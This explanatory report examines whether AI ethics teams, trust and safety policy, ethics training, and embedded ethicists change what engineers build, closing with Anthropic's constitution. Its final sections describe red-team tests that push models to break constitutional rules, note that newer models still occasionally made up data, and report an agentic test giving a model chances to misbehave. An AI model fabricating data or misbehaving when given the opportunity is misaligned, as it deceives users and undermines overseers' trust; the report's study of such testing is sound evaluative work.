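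An engineer who argues from customer satisfaction has to recommend helping the majority, which will leave the assistant misunderstanding dialect speakers more than seven times as often as everyone else. Someone who thinks a company shouldn't give one group much worse service would recommend helping dialect speakers instead, but has no business figure to support that choice.

Something similar happened to an engineer who wanted to promote better local content so that people would take part in community life. The product team resisted because a "little sliver of content" would not affect its main targets. A product manager working on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that there is "virtually no way" to get a problem fixed when ignoring it carries no legal risk for the company and fixing it would clearly harm the product's results.

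Legal arguments also narrow the work. One participant's team had worked on explaining AI systems to the people who use them, until it had to switch to legal compliance. The participant felt that the team was now serving the company and not its users. Concern for reputation can even cause harm. A company can avoid offensive answers by blocking every output that contains certain words for social groups, but this also removes harmless and useful answers about those groups, much as the C4 word list removed pages about sex education.

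These teams also face demands for numbers. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to look for proof that leaving the platform alone would lose the company more than slowing users down. He never saw evidence that strong. Engineers asked ethics staff what score on a fairness test, such as 80% or 85%, would be good enough, but there was often no legal standard or agreed answer. An ethics worker who names a figure lets the engineers continue their work but also decides how much unfairness the company will accept.

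Metcalf and colleagues worry that checklists and software packages can create an illusion that ethics "has been done". They trace the problem to habits of thought in the industry, including the beliefs that social problems have technical solutions and that talented engineers are the best people to find them. Engineers know best what their software can do, but they don't necessarily know how a landlord, an employer or an abusive partner will use it.

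### The case for small central teams

A director at a large technology company, whom Ali and colleagues call Siva, had never consulted its fairness team. He said it was "not possible for small teams to keep on auditing the entirety of products", and that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He also said he had never noticed an ethical problem near a launch, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racially biased algorithms. His point about team size is still a good one, because a few specialists can't sit in on every project at a company with hundreds of models.

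The usual solution is to build a tool once and share it. Teams told Ahlawat and colleagues they would try a metric on one product, improve it, and then add it to software used across the company. A product manager with a five-year plan was working on 20 high-priority products while building tools that would let every other team do the same work. Some central teams also maintained classifiers and lists of harmful content for the whole company. Engineers who had never met the ethics team could then use its work, and different products would treat the same content alike.

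Some companies had also added a responsible AI review to the privacy, accessibility and security reviews that a product must pass before release. Product teams knew the review was coming, so they had to think about possible harms beforehand. A required review also reaches managers who are least interested in ethics, whereas ethics staff who depend on goodwill tend to work with people who already agree with them.

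The drawback is that a central tool repeats its designers' value decisions in every product that uses it. A metric that compares how often a model wrongly rejects qualified people may suit a hiring system, but it won't detect insults from a chatbot. Moss and Metcalf make the related point that technology companies are good at solutions that work at scale, while ethical harms depend on context.

Central teams can also be hard to find. A manager of one told Varanasi and Goyal that several internal web pages pointed people in different directions. Some product teams arrived with a list of possible harms and ideas for addressing them. Others came because someone had told them to, and some did not know the central team existed. Elsewhere, senior staff had already chosen which values mattered, usually the ones closest to the company's business, such as customers' trust. An engineer working on conversation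 software said that by the time a project reached him, "the ethics of it was cleared".

Companies without a central team relied on what one manager called "vigilantes", employees who worked on responsible AI on their own initiative. They could choose the concerns that fitted their product, but they did this work on top of their normal jobs, and a few gave up. The companies' case for central tools is therefore strong for problems that recur across products. For new or unusual products, someone still has to work out what could go wrong before anyone can measure it.

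### How a written rule becomes a deleted post

Trust and safety staff make decisions on a far larger scale, many of them through software. If a platform bans threats, for example, policy staff write a rule that defines a threat. Human raters apply the rule to sample posts, and engineers train a classifier to predict the raters' verdicts. The classifier estimates the probability that each new post breaks the rule, and somebody sets the thresholds above which the platform deletes a post or sends it to a person for review.

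According to *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small language model for labelling content, policy writers generally aim for rules that leave reviewers as little room for judgement as possible. They keep adding details to cover unusual cases and instructions on when to escalate a case to specialists. Escalation is slow, so specialists can consider only a tiny fraction of decisions. Reviewers still reach different verdicts. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) lists reasons such as ambiguous posts, missing local knowledge and policies that change quickly.

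A rule can change meaning when engineers turn it into software. If most raters think a message is a threat and the rest think it is a joke between friends, a yes-or-no label records only the majority's view. The classifier is then trained on the words of the message, usually without any information about the friendship.

Blackwell ran six online workshops in June and July 2022 with 33 people who worked on content moderation, including current and former staff of Meta, Twitter, Google and Discord, as well as academics and campaigners. The participants agreed that no platform can be neutral, and that companies trying to appear so write vague policies that nobody can enforce consistently. They also thought classifiers are reliable only for content that people broadly agree about. A Twitter researcher said that an intimate image means something different in Saudi Arabia and in Finland, but that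 the company couldn't have separate policies for each country or culture.

More detailed policies don't necessarily help. A former trust and safety manager at TikTok complained of policies that were both unclear and overwhelmingly detailed because they avoided stating the community's norms. Blackwell has worked for Meta and Twitter and already knew many of the participants, which probably made them franker but may also have favoured people who shared her criticisms of the industry.

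Little research examines what happens when policy staff and engineers disagree, because studies of trust-and-safety workers have mostly been about outsourced moderators. The few available accounts suggest that policy staff have to rely on persuasion. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, used to find out who had the most influence on an engineering team and make sure that person attended when he presented his results. Engineers often feared that his suggestions would make their models less accurate, though he said this did not happen in practice. Ahlawat and colleagues describe a dispute in which product leaders wanted to make a platform more entertaining by showing less civic and political content of every kind. A team working on the reliability of information argued that some of this content was good for society.

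Engineers also have some discretion when there is no dispute. Ahlawat and colleagues cite research by Pääkkönen on cases where written rules don't settle what software should do, such as when an engineer adjusts a ranking system to fit a new content policy. The engineer has to interpret the policy, and the people who wrote it may never learn which interpretation the engineer chose.

Language models could give policy staff more control. With *ShieldGemma* (2024), a set of models for detecting harmful content, the same kind of written policy that guides human annotators can also instruct a classifier. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) goes further and describes giving the policy to a general language model as instructions. OpenAI has since released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies posts under a developer's written policy and explains each decision. Policy staff could in principle reword a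 rule and see the effect at once, without waiting for engineers to train a new classifier.

Neumann, Turk and Wyss (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, warn that a policy in a prompt never fully controls what a model does. Writing good prompts and adapting models also takes technical skill. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) found a significant gap between that skill and the expertise of trust and safety analysts, who know about subjects such as fraud or extremism. Until analysts learn to do this work, engineers will keep interpreting their rules for them.

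### Formal reviews and layoffs

Responsible AI work became more formal in the same years that companies were cutting the staff who did it. Few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described a required assessment at the start of a project. In 2023, Ahlawat and colleagues found companies that had several checkpoints before release, with named people responsible for approving each one. Some senior leaders read the documents closely enough to ask whether a team had picked only its best results. Teams had to make essential changes before launch but could leave others for a later version.

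Ali welcomed formal reviews because they give ethics staff some authority. But in Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), she warned that product teams might check off the steps they were willing to take and ignore the harder questions. The trend toward formal review has continued with the AI labs' safety frameworks and the White House timetable of December 2026, but neither replaces a team that checks whether a product works for a minority.

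Several companies dissolved or sharply reduced their AI ethics and trust and safety teams in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, according to *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026). Some of Ahlawat's participants lost their jobs before their interviews and others afterwards. One company laid off a senior employee who worked full time on AI ethics, and a volunteer informally took over some of the work, much as volunteers had done the work in 2019. Later closures are harder to count because a company can spread a team's members among its product groups without announcing the closure.

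The best-known cuts were at Twitter, now X. After Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, he dismissed half its workforce, including nearly a third of the trust and safety team, and reinstated more than 6,000 banned accounts. Blackwell cites research showing that the average proportion of hate speech quadrupled in the following weeks. This evidence is unusually direct because it measures what people posted instead of relying on an insider's impression. But the staff cuts and the return of banned users came at about the same time, so nobody can tell from the total how much each contributed.

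In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States, move trust and safety teams from California to Texas and greatly reduce its automatic detection of content that might break its rules. It described the changes as a defence of free expression. With less enforcement, a platform wrongly removes fewer posts but leaves more abuse in place. People disagree about which error is worse. The leaders of Meta and X made that choice for their companies, and their trust and safety staff had to carry it out whether or not they agreed.

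After layoffs, a company may still require an assessment for every launch but employ too few people to read the assessments properly. Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026) roughly estimates that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

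## Does ethics training change what engineers build?

Ethics training could help an engineer notice a problem, judge it well, intend to act on it, or build something different. Most studies measure noticing, judging or intending, because a questionnaire is cheaper than a comparison of finished models. But if a hiring model treats applicants unfairly, they benefit only if someone builds a better model, and engineers who notice more problems may not do so. Suppose 100 engineers each build a model, and a course raises the number who notice a certain flaw from 20 to 40. If only one in ten of those who notice it has the time and authority to fix it, the number of improved models rises from two to four.

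Researchers have also mostly tested things much smaller than a course, such as a reminder, a professional code or a document describing a dataset.

### Noticing a problem

A datasheet describes a dataset's contents, collection and suitable uses. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems. In July 2020, 23 people who worked with machine learning, eight of them students, each spent up to about 25 minutes planning a project while thinking aloud. In the scenario, a jewellery chain wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, then recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Boyd supplied 171 photographs, about 89% of which appeared to show white people and 71% men. She gave 11 randomly chosen participants a datasheet, and asked about ethics only at the end.

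Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical issue unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. If the datasheet made no difference, groups this small would still show a gap at least this large in its favour about 15% of the time.

The recordings are more persuasive than the totals because they show what people were reading when they spoke. Four participants raised their first issue while looking at the datasheet. Another read the whole datasheet but jokingly dismissed much of it, saying "don't care", until reaching a question about whether anyone had analysed how using the photographs would affect the people in them. The answer was no, and the participant said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable".

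Boyd's datasheet stated that the photographs came from a source whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people in them may not have agreed to publication. A datasheet written by a busy team might mention neither fact. The sessions also took place during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when racial bias in policing was constantly in the news, so both groups may have been more alert to it than usual.

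When Boyd finally asked about ethical or legal problems, all but one participant could name at least one. So most of those who had said nothing until then knew enough to see a problem, but hadn't connected it with the task or hadn't thought it worth mentioning. A manager who asks the question early in a project might achieve some of what a course is meant to do. Boyd warns that people may start answering "no" out of habit if the question appears on every form, and suggests asking it at irregular intervals.

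In a more recent study, *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), 15 small groups discussed ethics in technology design through role-play with AI agents. Participants' survey scores rose, with effect sizes of 1.43 for awareness of ethical issues and 1.28 for reasoning about consequences (researchers conventionally call 0.8 large). But these figures compare the same people before and after a session that made it obvious what the researchers cared about. They don't measure whether participants would notice a flawed dataset a month later, when nobody had mentioned ethics.

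### Judging what to do

Boyd's participants often noticed the same problem but disagreed about how to solve it. Many wanted to correct the shortage of women and people with darker skin in the photographs. Four wanted the photographs to match the shops' location or customers, and four wanted equal numbers from each group. Others wanted to match the US population or the population of criminals, or to keep adding photographs until the model was about equally accurate for everyone.

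These goals would produce different models. If 5% of a shop's customers are Black and the engineer can use 1,000 photographs, a training set that matches the customer base would include 50 Black faces, while one with equal numbers from five ethnic groups would include 200.

Some of the proposed solutions were poor. One participant planned to digitally darken photographs of white people. Another considered this but rejected it because facial features differ as well as skin. Many participants were uneasy about privacy and consent, but only two considered doing anything about it. More encouragingly, four participants suggested replacing the photographs altogether, and all four had a datasheet.

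Participants also disagreed about inductive risk, in this case whether false alarms or missed thefts were worse. One worried that a false alarm could put an innocent person's life in danger if the shop called the police, and asked whether that was worth it to save a $500 ring. Another preferred extra false alarms to missing a thief. A datasheet can't resolve this disagreement, and researchers can't grade engineers' judgement on it without first deciding which answers are right. That is probably one reason studies of training so often measure awareness instead.

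### Intending to act

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes a code of ethics meant to guide ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it does. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was built on the ACM code and saw a short version of it, with a link to the full text. The rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose what they would do in 11 situations, many based on questions programmers had posted online.

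The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among either students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars detected emissions tests and kept pollution within the legal limit only during them. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would build the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

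The code could still have had a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, the study was probably too small to detect a difference of less than about 19 percentage points. The comparison group had also just read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured only what a written code adds to that message. Several earlier studies in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, while others found no effect.

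Knowing about a real scandal may have more effect. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case said they would build the software, though students who follow such news may already care more about ethics. McNamara and colleagues suggest helping developers see how their own decisions resemble infamous ones. But Nahar and colleagues suspect that news stories about race and gender are partly why engineers overlook other risks.

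A message about responsibility had a clearer effect in *'It wasn't me'* (Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons, 2024), an online experiment with 263 programmers in the United States. Some read a narrative in which people direct technology and are responsible for it, while others read one in which technology develops beyond human control. Programmers who read about human responsibility expressed a stronger intention to correct bias in AI. The difference appeared among those who were more comfortable with inequality between social groups. The more egalitarian programmers intended to correct bias whichever narrative they read.

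The experiment compared two opposing messages, so the gap may exist partly because the talk of uncontrollable technology discouraged people. Stating an intention to correct the bias was also easy, since nobody had to miss a deadline to do it, and we can't tell from the programmers' answers whether they would have known how.

### Building something different

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, measured what engineers built. In an experiment that began in 2019, about 400 machine learning engineers each developed a model to predict people's maths test scores from the kind of information found in a job application. Each model then made predictions for 20,000 people who were not in its training data, for a total of 8.2 million predictions. The researchers knew these people's real scores, so they could measure every error. They also had the models assess pairs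 of candidates who were identical except for gender.

The engineers were randomly assigned to four groups. In their registered plan, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the biased data as a "dataset of convenience" with realistic gaps that put women at a disadvantage.

| Group | Training data | Help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Biased | None | The baseline for the other groups |
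| Better data | Representative | None | The main reduction in bias |
| Reminder | Biased | A non-technical reminder that data can be biased | More accurate predictions, mainly through lower variance |
| Reminder and guidance | Biased | The reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting for unrepresentative samples | Less bias among engineers who understood the paper, but most did not follow it |

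With better data, the engineers spent more hours on their models and responded more strongly to rewards for accuracy, probably because each extra hour achieved more. This additional effort accounted for a third of the benefit of better data.

The result for the reminder depends on the difference between bias and variance. In an invented example, a woman's real score is 260, and three engineers' models predict 220, 240 and 260. The average prediction is 240, so the models have a bias of 20 points against her. Variance is the spread of the predictions around that average. Inaccuracy is often measured by the average squared error, which here is (40² + 20² + 0²)/3, or about 667.

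If a reminder makes the engineers more careful, their models might predict 230, 240 and 250. The average squared error falls to about 467, but their predictions for her are still 20 points too low on average. The reminder in the experiment worked mostly this way. A company would be less likely to end up with a very bad model, which is worth a one-sentence reminder, but women as a group would gain little.

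The technical guidance covered ways to reduce bias by correcting for an unrepresentative sample, such as giving more weight to underrepresented groups. Engineers who understood this advice did reduce bias, but most didn't understand it, and their models turned out worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. It's also unclear how much the guidance helped the engineers who understood it, because they may have been more skilled from the start. The researchers chose at random who received the guidance but couldn't choose who understood it.

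Female engineers, minority engineers and engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers did not write less biased code. But two men's models were more likely to make the same mistakes than a man's and a woman's, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's was more accurate than averaging two men's. A mixed-gender team could therefore build a more accurate system even if none of its members is less biased than the others.

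About 80% of the engineers were taking a machine learning bootcamp at a university, where the task was graded homework. They averaged 1.2 years of work experience. The others were 60 freelancers with nearly four years' experience, although the original plan was to hire 200 developers. The paper says these 60 were 20% of all subjects, but 60 out of 400 is 15%. Busy professionals might ignore technical advice even more often than students working for a grade, or they might understand it better.

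A bigger limitation is that the guidance taught statistics, not ethics. The researchers had already made the main value decisions by choosing maths scores as the target and accuracy across the whole population as the goal. An engineer who reduced bias could therefore expect a better grade. At work, the test data often have the same gaps as the training data, so correcting the bias may bring an engineer no reward or even make the model look worse.

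Later research has done little to fill this gap, and Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments in their review.

### Google's moral imagination workshops

Google has tried training that is much closer to a real course. Between 2019 and 2025, its staff ran more than 70 "moral imagination" workshops for about 1,000 people, usually lasting one or two days. The facilitators wrote each team a story about the future of its product. Participants played users, regulators, affected communities or people misusing the technology, then discussed whose interests were at stake. They finished by writing commitments, such as a design change or further investigation, to include in the team's plans.

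*Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) draws on notes and materials from the workshops, interviews with facilitators and some participants, and observations of ten sessions. It reports signs of continuing attention when a team put its commitments into the documents it already used to plan its work. Workshops that ended in general discussion typically left little trace.

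In one workshop, participants found the exercises irrelevant, so the facilitators dropped the agenda and asked which technical problem worried them most. The team identified a conflict between fairness and the need to scale its system, and revised its commitments for the next development cycle. In another workshop, a senior manager dominated the discussion by justifying decisions he had already made. The facilitators began collecting written answers before anyone spoke, and by the afternoon junior engineers were raising concerns that challenged him.

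These accounts suggest that a workshop can change what a team discusses and plans, but they are weak evidence that it changes a product. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that they did no formal evaluation, did not systematically check whether teams kept their commitments, and cannot rule out self-serving bias. All seven worked at Google during at least part of the research, and three still work for Google or Google DeepMind and own shares in the parent company. The teams also volunteered, so those that later paid attention to fairness might have done so without the workshop.

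After more than 50 workshops, Lange, Keeling and colleagues wrote in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (2023) that they were studying the method's effectiveness in other work. The 2026 paper still presents its findings as hypotheses. Google could test them by randomly assigning half the teams that sign up to attend immediately and the other half to attend six months later, then comparing what each group changed during those six months.

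Bad ethics training may also make engineers less willing to listen to later training. In the interviews, participants who had taken corporate ethics training often doubted that philosophy was relevant to their work. Those who saw ethics as an obstacle to innovation had often just come from a mandatory course or a disappointing ethics review. Some workshops had similar trouble when facilitators used terms like "deontology" or misunderstood the technology.

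### What university classes change

The best evidence that an ethics class can change behaviour comes from *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), a study of students' lunches by Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article, could watch a video, and took part in a 50-minute discussion. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, from before and after the class.

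The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat, and stayed at 52% in the charity group. In a questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory-farmed animals was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. So even a short class can influence what people do, and the receipts are much better evidence of this than students' own reports would be.

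Acting on ethics training is harder for an engineer than it was for these students. The class told them which decision to think about, and they could act on it alone at their next meal. An engineer has to recognise that setting a default threshold or deleting a row is a decision, and may then need a manager's permission to change it, which is why some researchers think engineers lack power more than knowledge.

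Evaluations of ethics teaching in computer science have mostly relied on students' own reports. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* describes two of them. In a 2019 evaluation of guest lectures on ethics, 85% of students agreed that the lecture had made them more interested in the moral issues it covered. A 2022 study found that first-year students became more interested in ethics and more confident about handling ethical issues after a module within a technical course. Greater confidence is useful only if skill improves too. For example, an engineer may be confident that deleting the column recording sex has removed the bias, even though other columns can still indicate a person's sex.

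*Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) compared students who had completed computing ethics courses with those who had not. Students who had taken a course scored higher on personal effectiveness and on how responsive they thought the system was, even after accounting for demographic differences. The courses seemed less successful at teaching students to appreciate diverse perspectives and social justice. However, students who already felt able to change things may have been more likely to choose an ethics course, so the courses may not have caused the difference.

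Ethics training may also be too far removed from the job. Ali and colleagues, who interviewed engineers about how they apply ethical principles, argue that students mostly learn the principles in the abstract and rarely see how ethical problems arise in designing an AI system. Researchers know little about whether the lessons carry over. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), which covers teaching ethics alongside the mathematical theory of computing, reports no known test of whether students taught this way reason better about ethics in later technical courses.

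A university could test this fairly cheaply by giving a randomly chosen half of a class an ethics module, setting everyone the same modelling assignment a year later, and comparing how well the two groups' models work for minorities. Such an experiment would combine a delayed test, which most evaluations lack, with the kind of measurement Cowgill and colleagues used.

### Which training is worth giving?

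Of the training tested so far, only the bias reminder and the statistical guidance have changed engineers' models in a controlled experiment. The reminder did little to reduce bias, and the guidance reduced bias only for the minority of engineers who understood it. Ethics modules, group discussions and messages about responsibility have changed what people say they notice, believe or intend. Reading a professional code had no detectable effect on intentions. Google's workshops may have changed some teams' plans, but it's unclear how many because there was no comparison group.

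A company that wants fairer models should therefore spend first on better data. If it also pays for training, the most promising kind would have engineers practise a correction on their own data until they can do it, because most engineers who received only written instructions did not follow them.

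## Does involving ethicists change the outcome?

A company can hire an ethicist instead of training its engineers in ethics. Ethicists practise noticing moral questions, clarifying vague concepts and finding weak steps in arguments. For example, if an engineer says that a hiring model selects fewer women only because fewer are qualified, an ethicist could ask why fewer are qualified and whether the job needs the qualification.

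### Are ethicists experts on right and wrong?

Those questions help the engineer think, but they don't settle which fairness metric to use. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an ethicist can settle it. C. D. Broad, in *Ethics and the History of Philosophy* (1952), held that moral philosophers have no information about right and wrong that the public lacks. Peter Singer replied in *Moral Experts* (1972) that someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, and has time to gather facts and think about them, should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone who doesn't.

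David Archard agreed with Broad in *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts* (2011), though he rejected the usual argument that philosophers disagree too much to be experts. He argued instead that even an elaborate moral theory rests on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know and live by.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman asked philosophers and non-philosophers to judge pairs of moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, or to push someone into its path. The order of the cases affected the philosophers' answers as much as anyone else's. An ethicist's first reaction to a case may therefore be no more reliable than an engineer's, even if the ethicist is better at setting out the considerations.

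Even a reliable moral expert would not automatically have the right to decide. The political philosopher David Estlund's reply to such an expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor usually knows more about a treatment than the patient does, yet the patient may refuse it. Job applicants never agreed to let an ethicist, an engineer or an executive choose between their privacy and a more thorough check for discrimination. Estlund's objection therefore applies to all three, and is no reason to leave the decision with engineers and executives.

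### The embedded ethics proposal

Most proposals let ethicists advise but leave the decision to someone else. An embedded ethicist works inside a development team throughout a project. *Embedded ethics* (McLennan, Fiske and colleagues, 2022) recommended this for medical AI. It argued that published principles are too general to guide technical work, that few developers have the training to apply them, and that ethics committees usually see a product after much of the design is finished.

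Ideally, the ethicist belongs to the team. If that costs too much, an ethicist from elsewhere should join its meetings regularly from the start. McLennan and colleagues think calling an ethicist only when developers notice a problem is not enough, because developers may overlook problems. This matters for implicit choices, which by definition nobody has considered. The ethicist should also say which moral theory an argument relies on and why that theory suits the project. McLennan and colleagues would accept sociologists and anthropologists of technology as well as people with ethics degrees, so results from such projects are not evidence about ethicists alone.

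The proposal doesn't specify who makes the final decision. The lead developer could keep it, much as a doctor remains responsible for a patient after consulting a hospital ethicist, or the team could share it. McLennan and colleagues advise teams to settle this at the start and to agree on how to handle disagreements. They warn that leaders with far more power than the ethicist may ignore the advice or use the ethicist's presence to avoid responsibility, and that enforcement will probably be necessary at times.

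Advocates nevertheless present embedded ethicists to companies as helpers. In Northeastern University's *Collaborative, Customized, and Integrated AI Ethics*, one advocate recalls telling teams, "We're not here to police you – we just want to help." Engineers are likely to speak more openly to a helper than to an inspector, but they can also ignore a helper more easily.

### What embedded ethicists have produced

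Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have tried the approach in seven health projects since 2019. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2025) describes their work, including these examples.

| Project | What the embedded researchers did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Software for diagnosis in dermatology and radiology | Ran a workshop on the model's intended uses and limits | The team's paper discussed the limits, and an appendix described them for future users |
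| Software to advise on moral dilemmas in hospitals | Looked for relevant facts missing from the data | The team added them to the dataset and to the screen where users enter a case |
| Software to find abnormalities in chest X-rays | Tested performance by sex, race and age | The gap between men and women was larger among old patients, which put old women at a particular disadvantage |
| Brain implants for mental illness | Observed researchers and their patients | They identified a need for plans for what happens to patients when a trial ends |
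| Robots to assist older people | Asked nursing students about possible designs | The students suggested uses the engineers had not thought of |

The additions to the hospital software are the clearest change to a product. A program that compares treatments only by how long they might extend life would favour one that gives a patient six more months in severe pain. Adding quality of life to the comparison might change that result. The X-ray tests found a problem, but Willem and colleagues do not report that anyone corrected it. An engineer with no training in ethics could also have run the same tests.

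Other results are the researchers' own judgements. For example, they found it "particularly productive" to have robotics engineers and nurses build a care robot out of Lego. The group then wrote a shared framework for responsible research. Willem and colleagues say this framework guided later work, but they don't name a design that changed because of it. They also had no similar projects without embedded researchers for comparison, and several of them wrote the 2022 proposal.

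Ethicists in two large US research consortia had a harder time. Federal funders had required the consortia to include ethics in their biomedical AI projects. For a 2026 study, researchers interviewed 17 people involved, eight of them with expertise in ethics or bioethics. The funders wanted "ethically sourced" data, but one ethicist said nobody knew what that meant. Some data scientists thought ethics meant removing statistical bias from an algorithm. The ethicists also wanted to ask who had a say in collecting the data and whom the results might harm.

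The funders tied continued support to collecting data on schedule, so project leaders prioritized data collection. One ethics team planned a community council to advise on the collection, but the budget was not available for a year, and by then collection had begun. Another team held office hours, but few people came, and they mostly asked technical questions. When reviewers gave some projects' ethics plans low scores, a funder told those projects to replace their ethics teams with teams from unsuccessful applications, who then had to work with goals they had not helped set.

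Most of this evidence comes from people working on ethics, and the researchers did not examine whether the ethicists' work made the datasets better or worse. But some of it does not depend on anyone's opinion of ethicists. For example, a council that first meets after data collection starts cannot advise on how to start it. The interviews also suggest that a committed leader can help. One person credited a project head with making sure colleagues listened. In another project, which had no embedded ethicist, a data scientist led the ethics work through hackathons.

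### Fisher's laboratory studies and Stanford's review

Erik Fisher tried a similar approach in the mid-2000s, when he joined a nanotechnology laboratory at the University of Colorado as an embedded humanist. He regularly asked engineers what decision they faced, what they were considering, what else they could do and what might follow. *Midstream Modulation of Technology* (Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham, 2006) describes the aim as influencing research after funders have approved it but before a product reaches the public. A programme that began in 2009 extended the method to about 20 laboratories, with ten doctoral students each studying two.

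Reports from these laboratories describe changes to experiments, safety practices and waste disposal. Some scientists said the conversations broadened their thinking. The changes are better evidence than the opinions, because an outsider could check whether a laboratory now handles its waste differently. It is harder to tell whether the questions caused a change, since the visitor who asked them usually also wrote the report, and the scientists might have made the change anyway. Fisher's method suits implicit choices well, because the engineer has to name an alternative to something they were about to do by habit.

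Applicants to a large AI grant programme at Stanford University cannot receive their money until they complete the university's Ethics and Society Review, which gives the review a power that embedded researchers usually lack. Applicants describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them, and a panel from several disciplines responds and can ask for more. Bernstein and colleagues, who developed the review, reported on its first year in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year and most often raised harm to minorities, the need to involve a wider range of people, possible misuse and unrepresentative data.

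In surveys and interviews, 58% of researchers felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to use it again. However, they gave these opinions to the people who ran the review. The written plans are firmer evidence, but they show what researchers promised before they had the money. Finding out whether the review changed the research would require comparing the plans with the finished projects. The panel also reviews projects before most of the work begins, so it cannot comment on a threshold that someone sets two years later.

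### Philosophers at AI companies

AI companies have hired several philosophers. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) lists Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic, and Iason Gabriel, Adam Bales, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini and Julia Haas at Google DeepMind. In July 2026, Harvey Lederman announced that he was joining Anthropic to work on alignment and character.

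Philosophers who work with AI companies do quite different jobs. DeepMind's philosophers study subjects ranging from political philosophy to animal cognition, according to Humanists Australia's *Philosophy Matters*, and one runs moral imagination workshops for engineers. Others advise companies from outside. Samuel Elgin, commenting on the Daily Nous list, wrote that he gives a company's model a moral dilemma, challenges the weak points in its argument and reports how well it reasoned. He said the programming was completely beyond him, so he probably can't see what engineers do with his reports.

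The best-documented work by company philosophers is Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. Anthropic's researchers wrote the first version in 2022. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), it had fewer than 350 words, and its developers acknowledged choosing its principles "in an ad-hoc manner for research purposes". A more substantial version followed in 2023, with principles from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

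The current version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), came out on 21 January 2026. Its two lead authors, Askell and Carlsmith, are philosophers. The other named authors are Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky, along with "several Claude models". Carlsmith had been at Anthropic for only about two months, based on his plan in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) to start in mid-November.

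The new constitution is 79 pages long, and much of it gives reasons. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), the hope is that a model able to understand the reasons will handle new situations better than one trained to follow rules. The paper also argues that the constitution's stated limits and its structure create risks. One limit is that it covers only Anthropic's general-use Claude models, and not every specialised model.

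### Do the models follow the constitution?

The constitution matters to users only if it changes what Claude does. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* describes a test in which researchers split Anthropic's constitution into 205 rules and OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, into 197. An AI system then held long conversations with each model and pushed it to break the rules. According to Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026), newer Claude models trained on the constitution broke far fewer of its rules than older Claude models did. The newer models still made up data occasionally. Some rules also conflicted, such as when someone instructs the model to lie.

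The researchers warned that their method was noisy, and a second method found violations that the first had missed. Newer models are also more capable than older ones and were trained differently in other ways, so the constitution may not account for all of the improvement.

Anthropic's own test deals with part of this problem. *Constitutional Adherence*, a set of notes on the company's published test results, describes an AI investigator that looks for situations where the constitution asks for something different from what a generally well-behaved model would do. The investigator then scores the model's response from −3, a clear violation, to +3. A high score in such a situation is better evidence of the constitution's influence than ordinary good behaviour. But Anthropic chose the situations and the scoring, and it has an interest in the result.

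Anthropic has also tested moral reasoning as training material, using a small set of conversations in which the model advises people about ethical dilemmas. It then had the trained model work on its own with software tools and gave it an opportunity to misbehave. The rate of misbehaviour fell to zero. Training the model to give ethical advice thus improved its own conduct, an effect that researchers have struggled to show for ethics courses taken by people.

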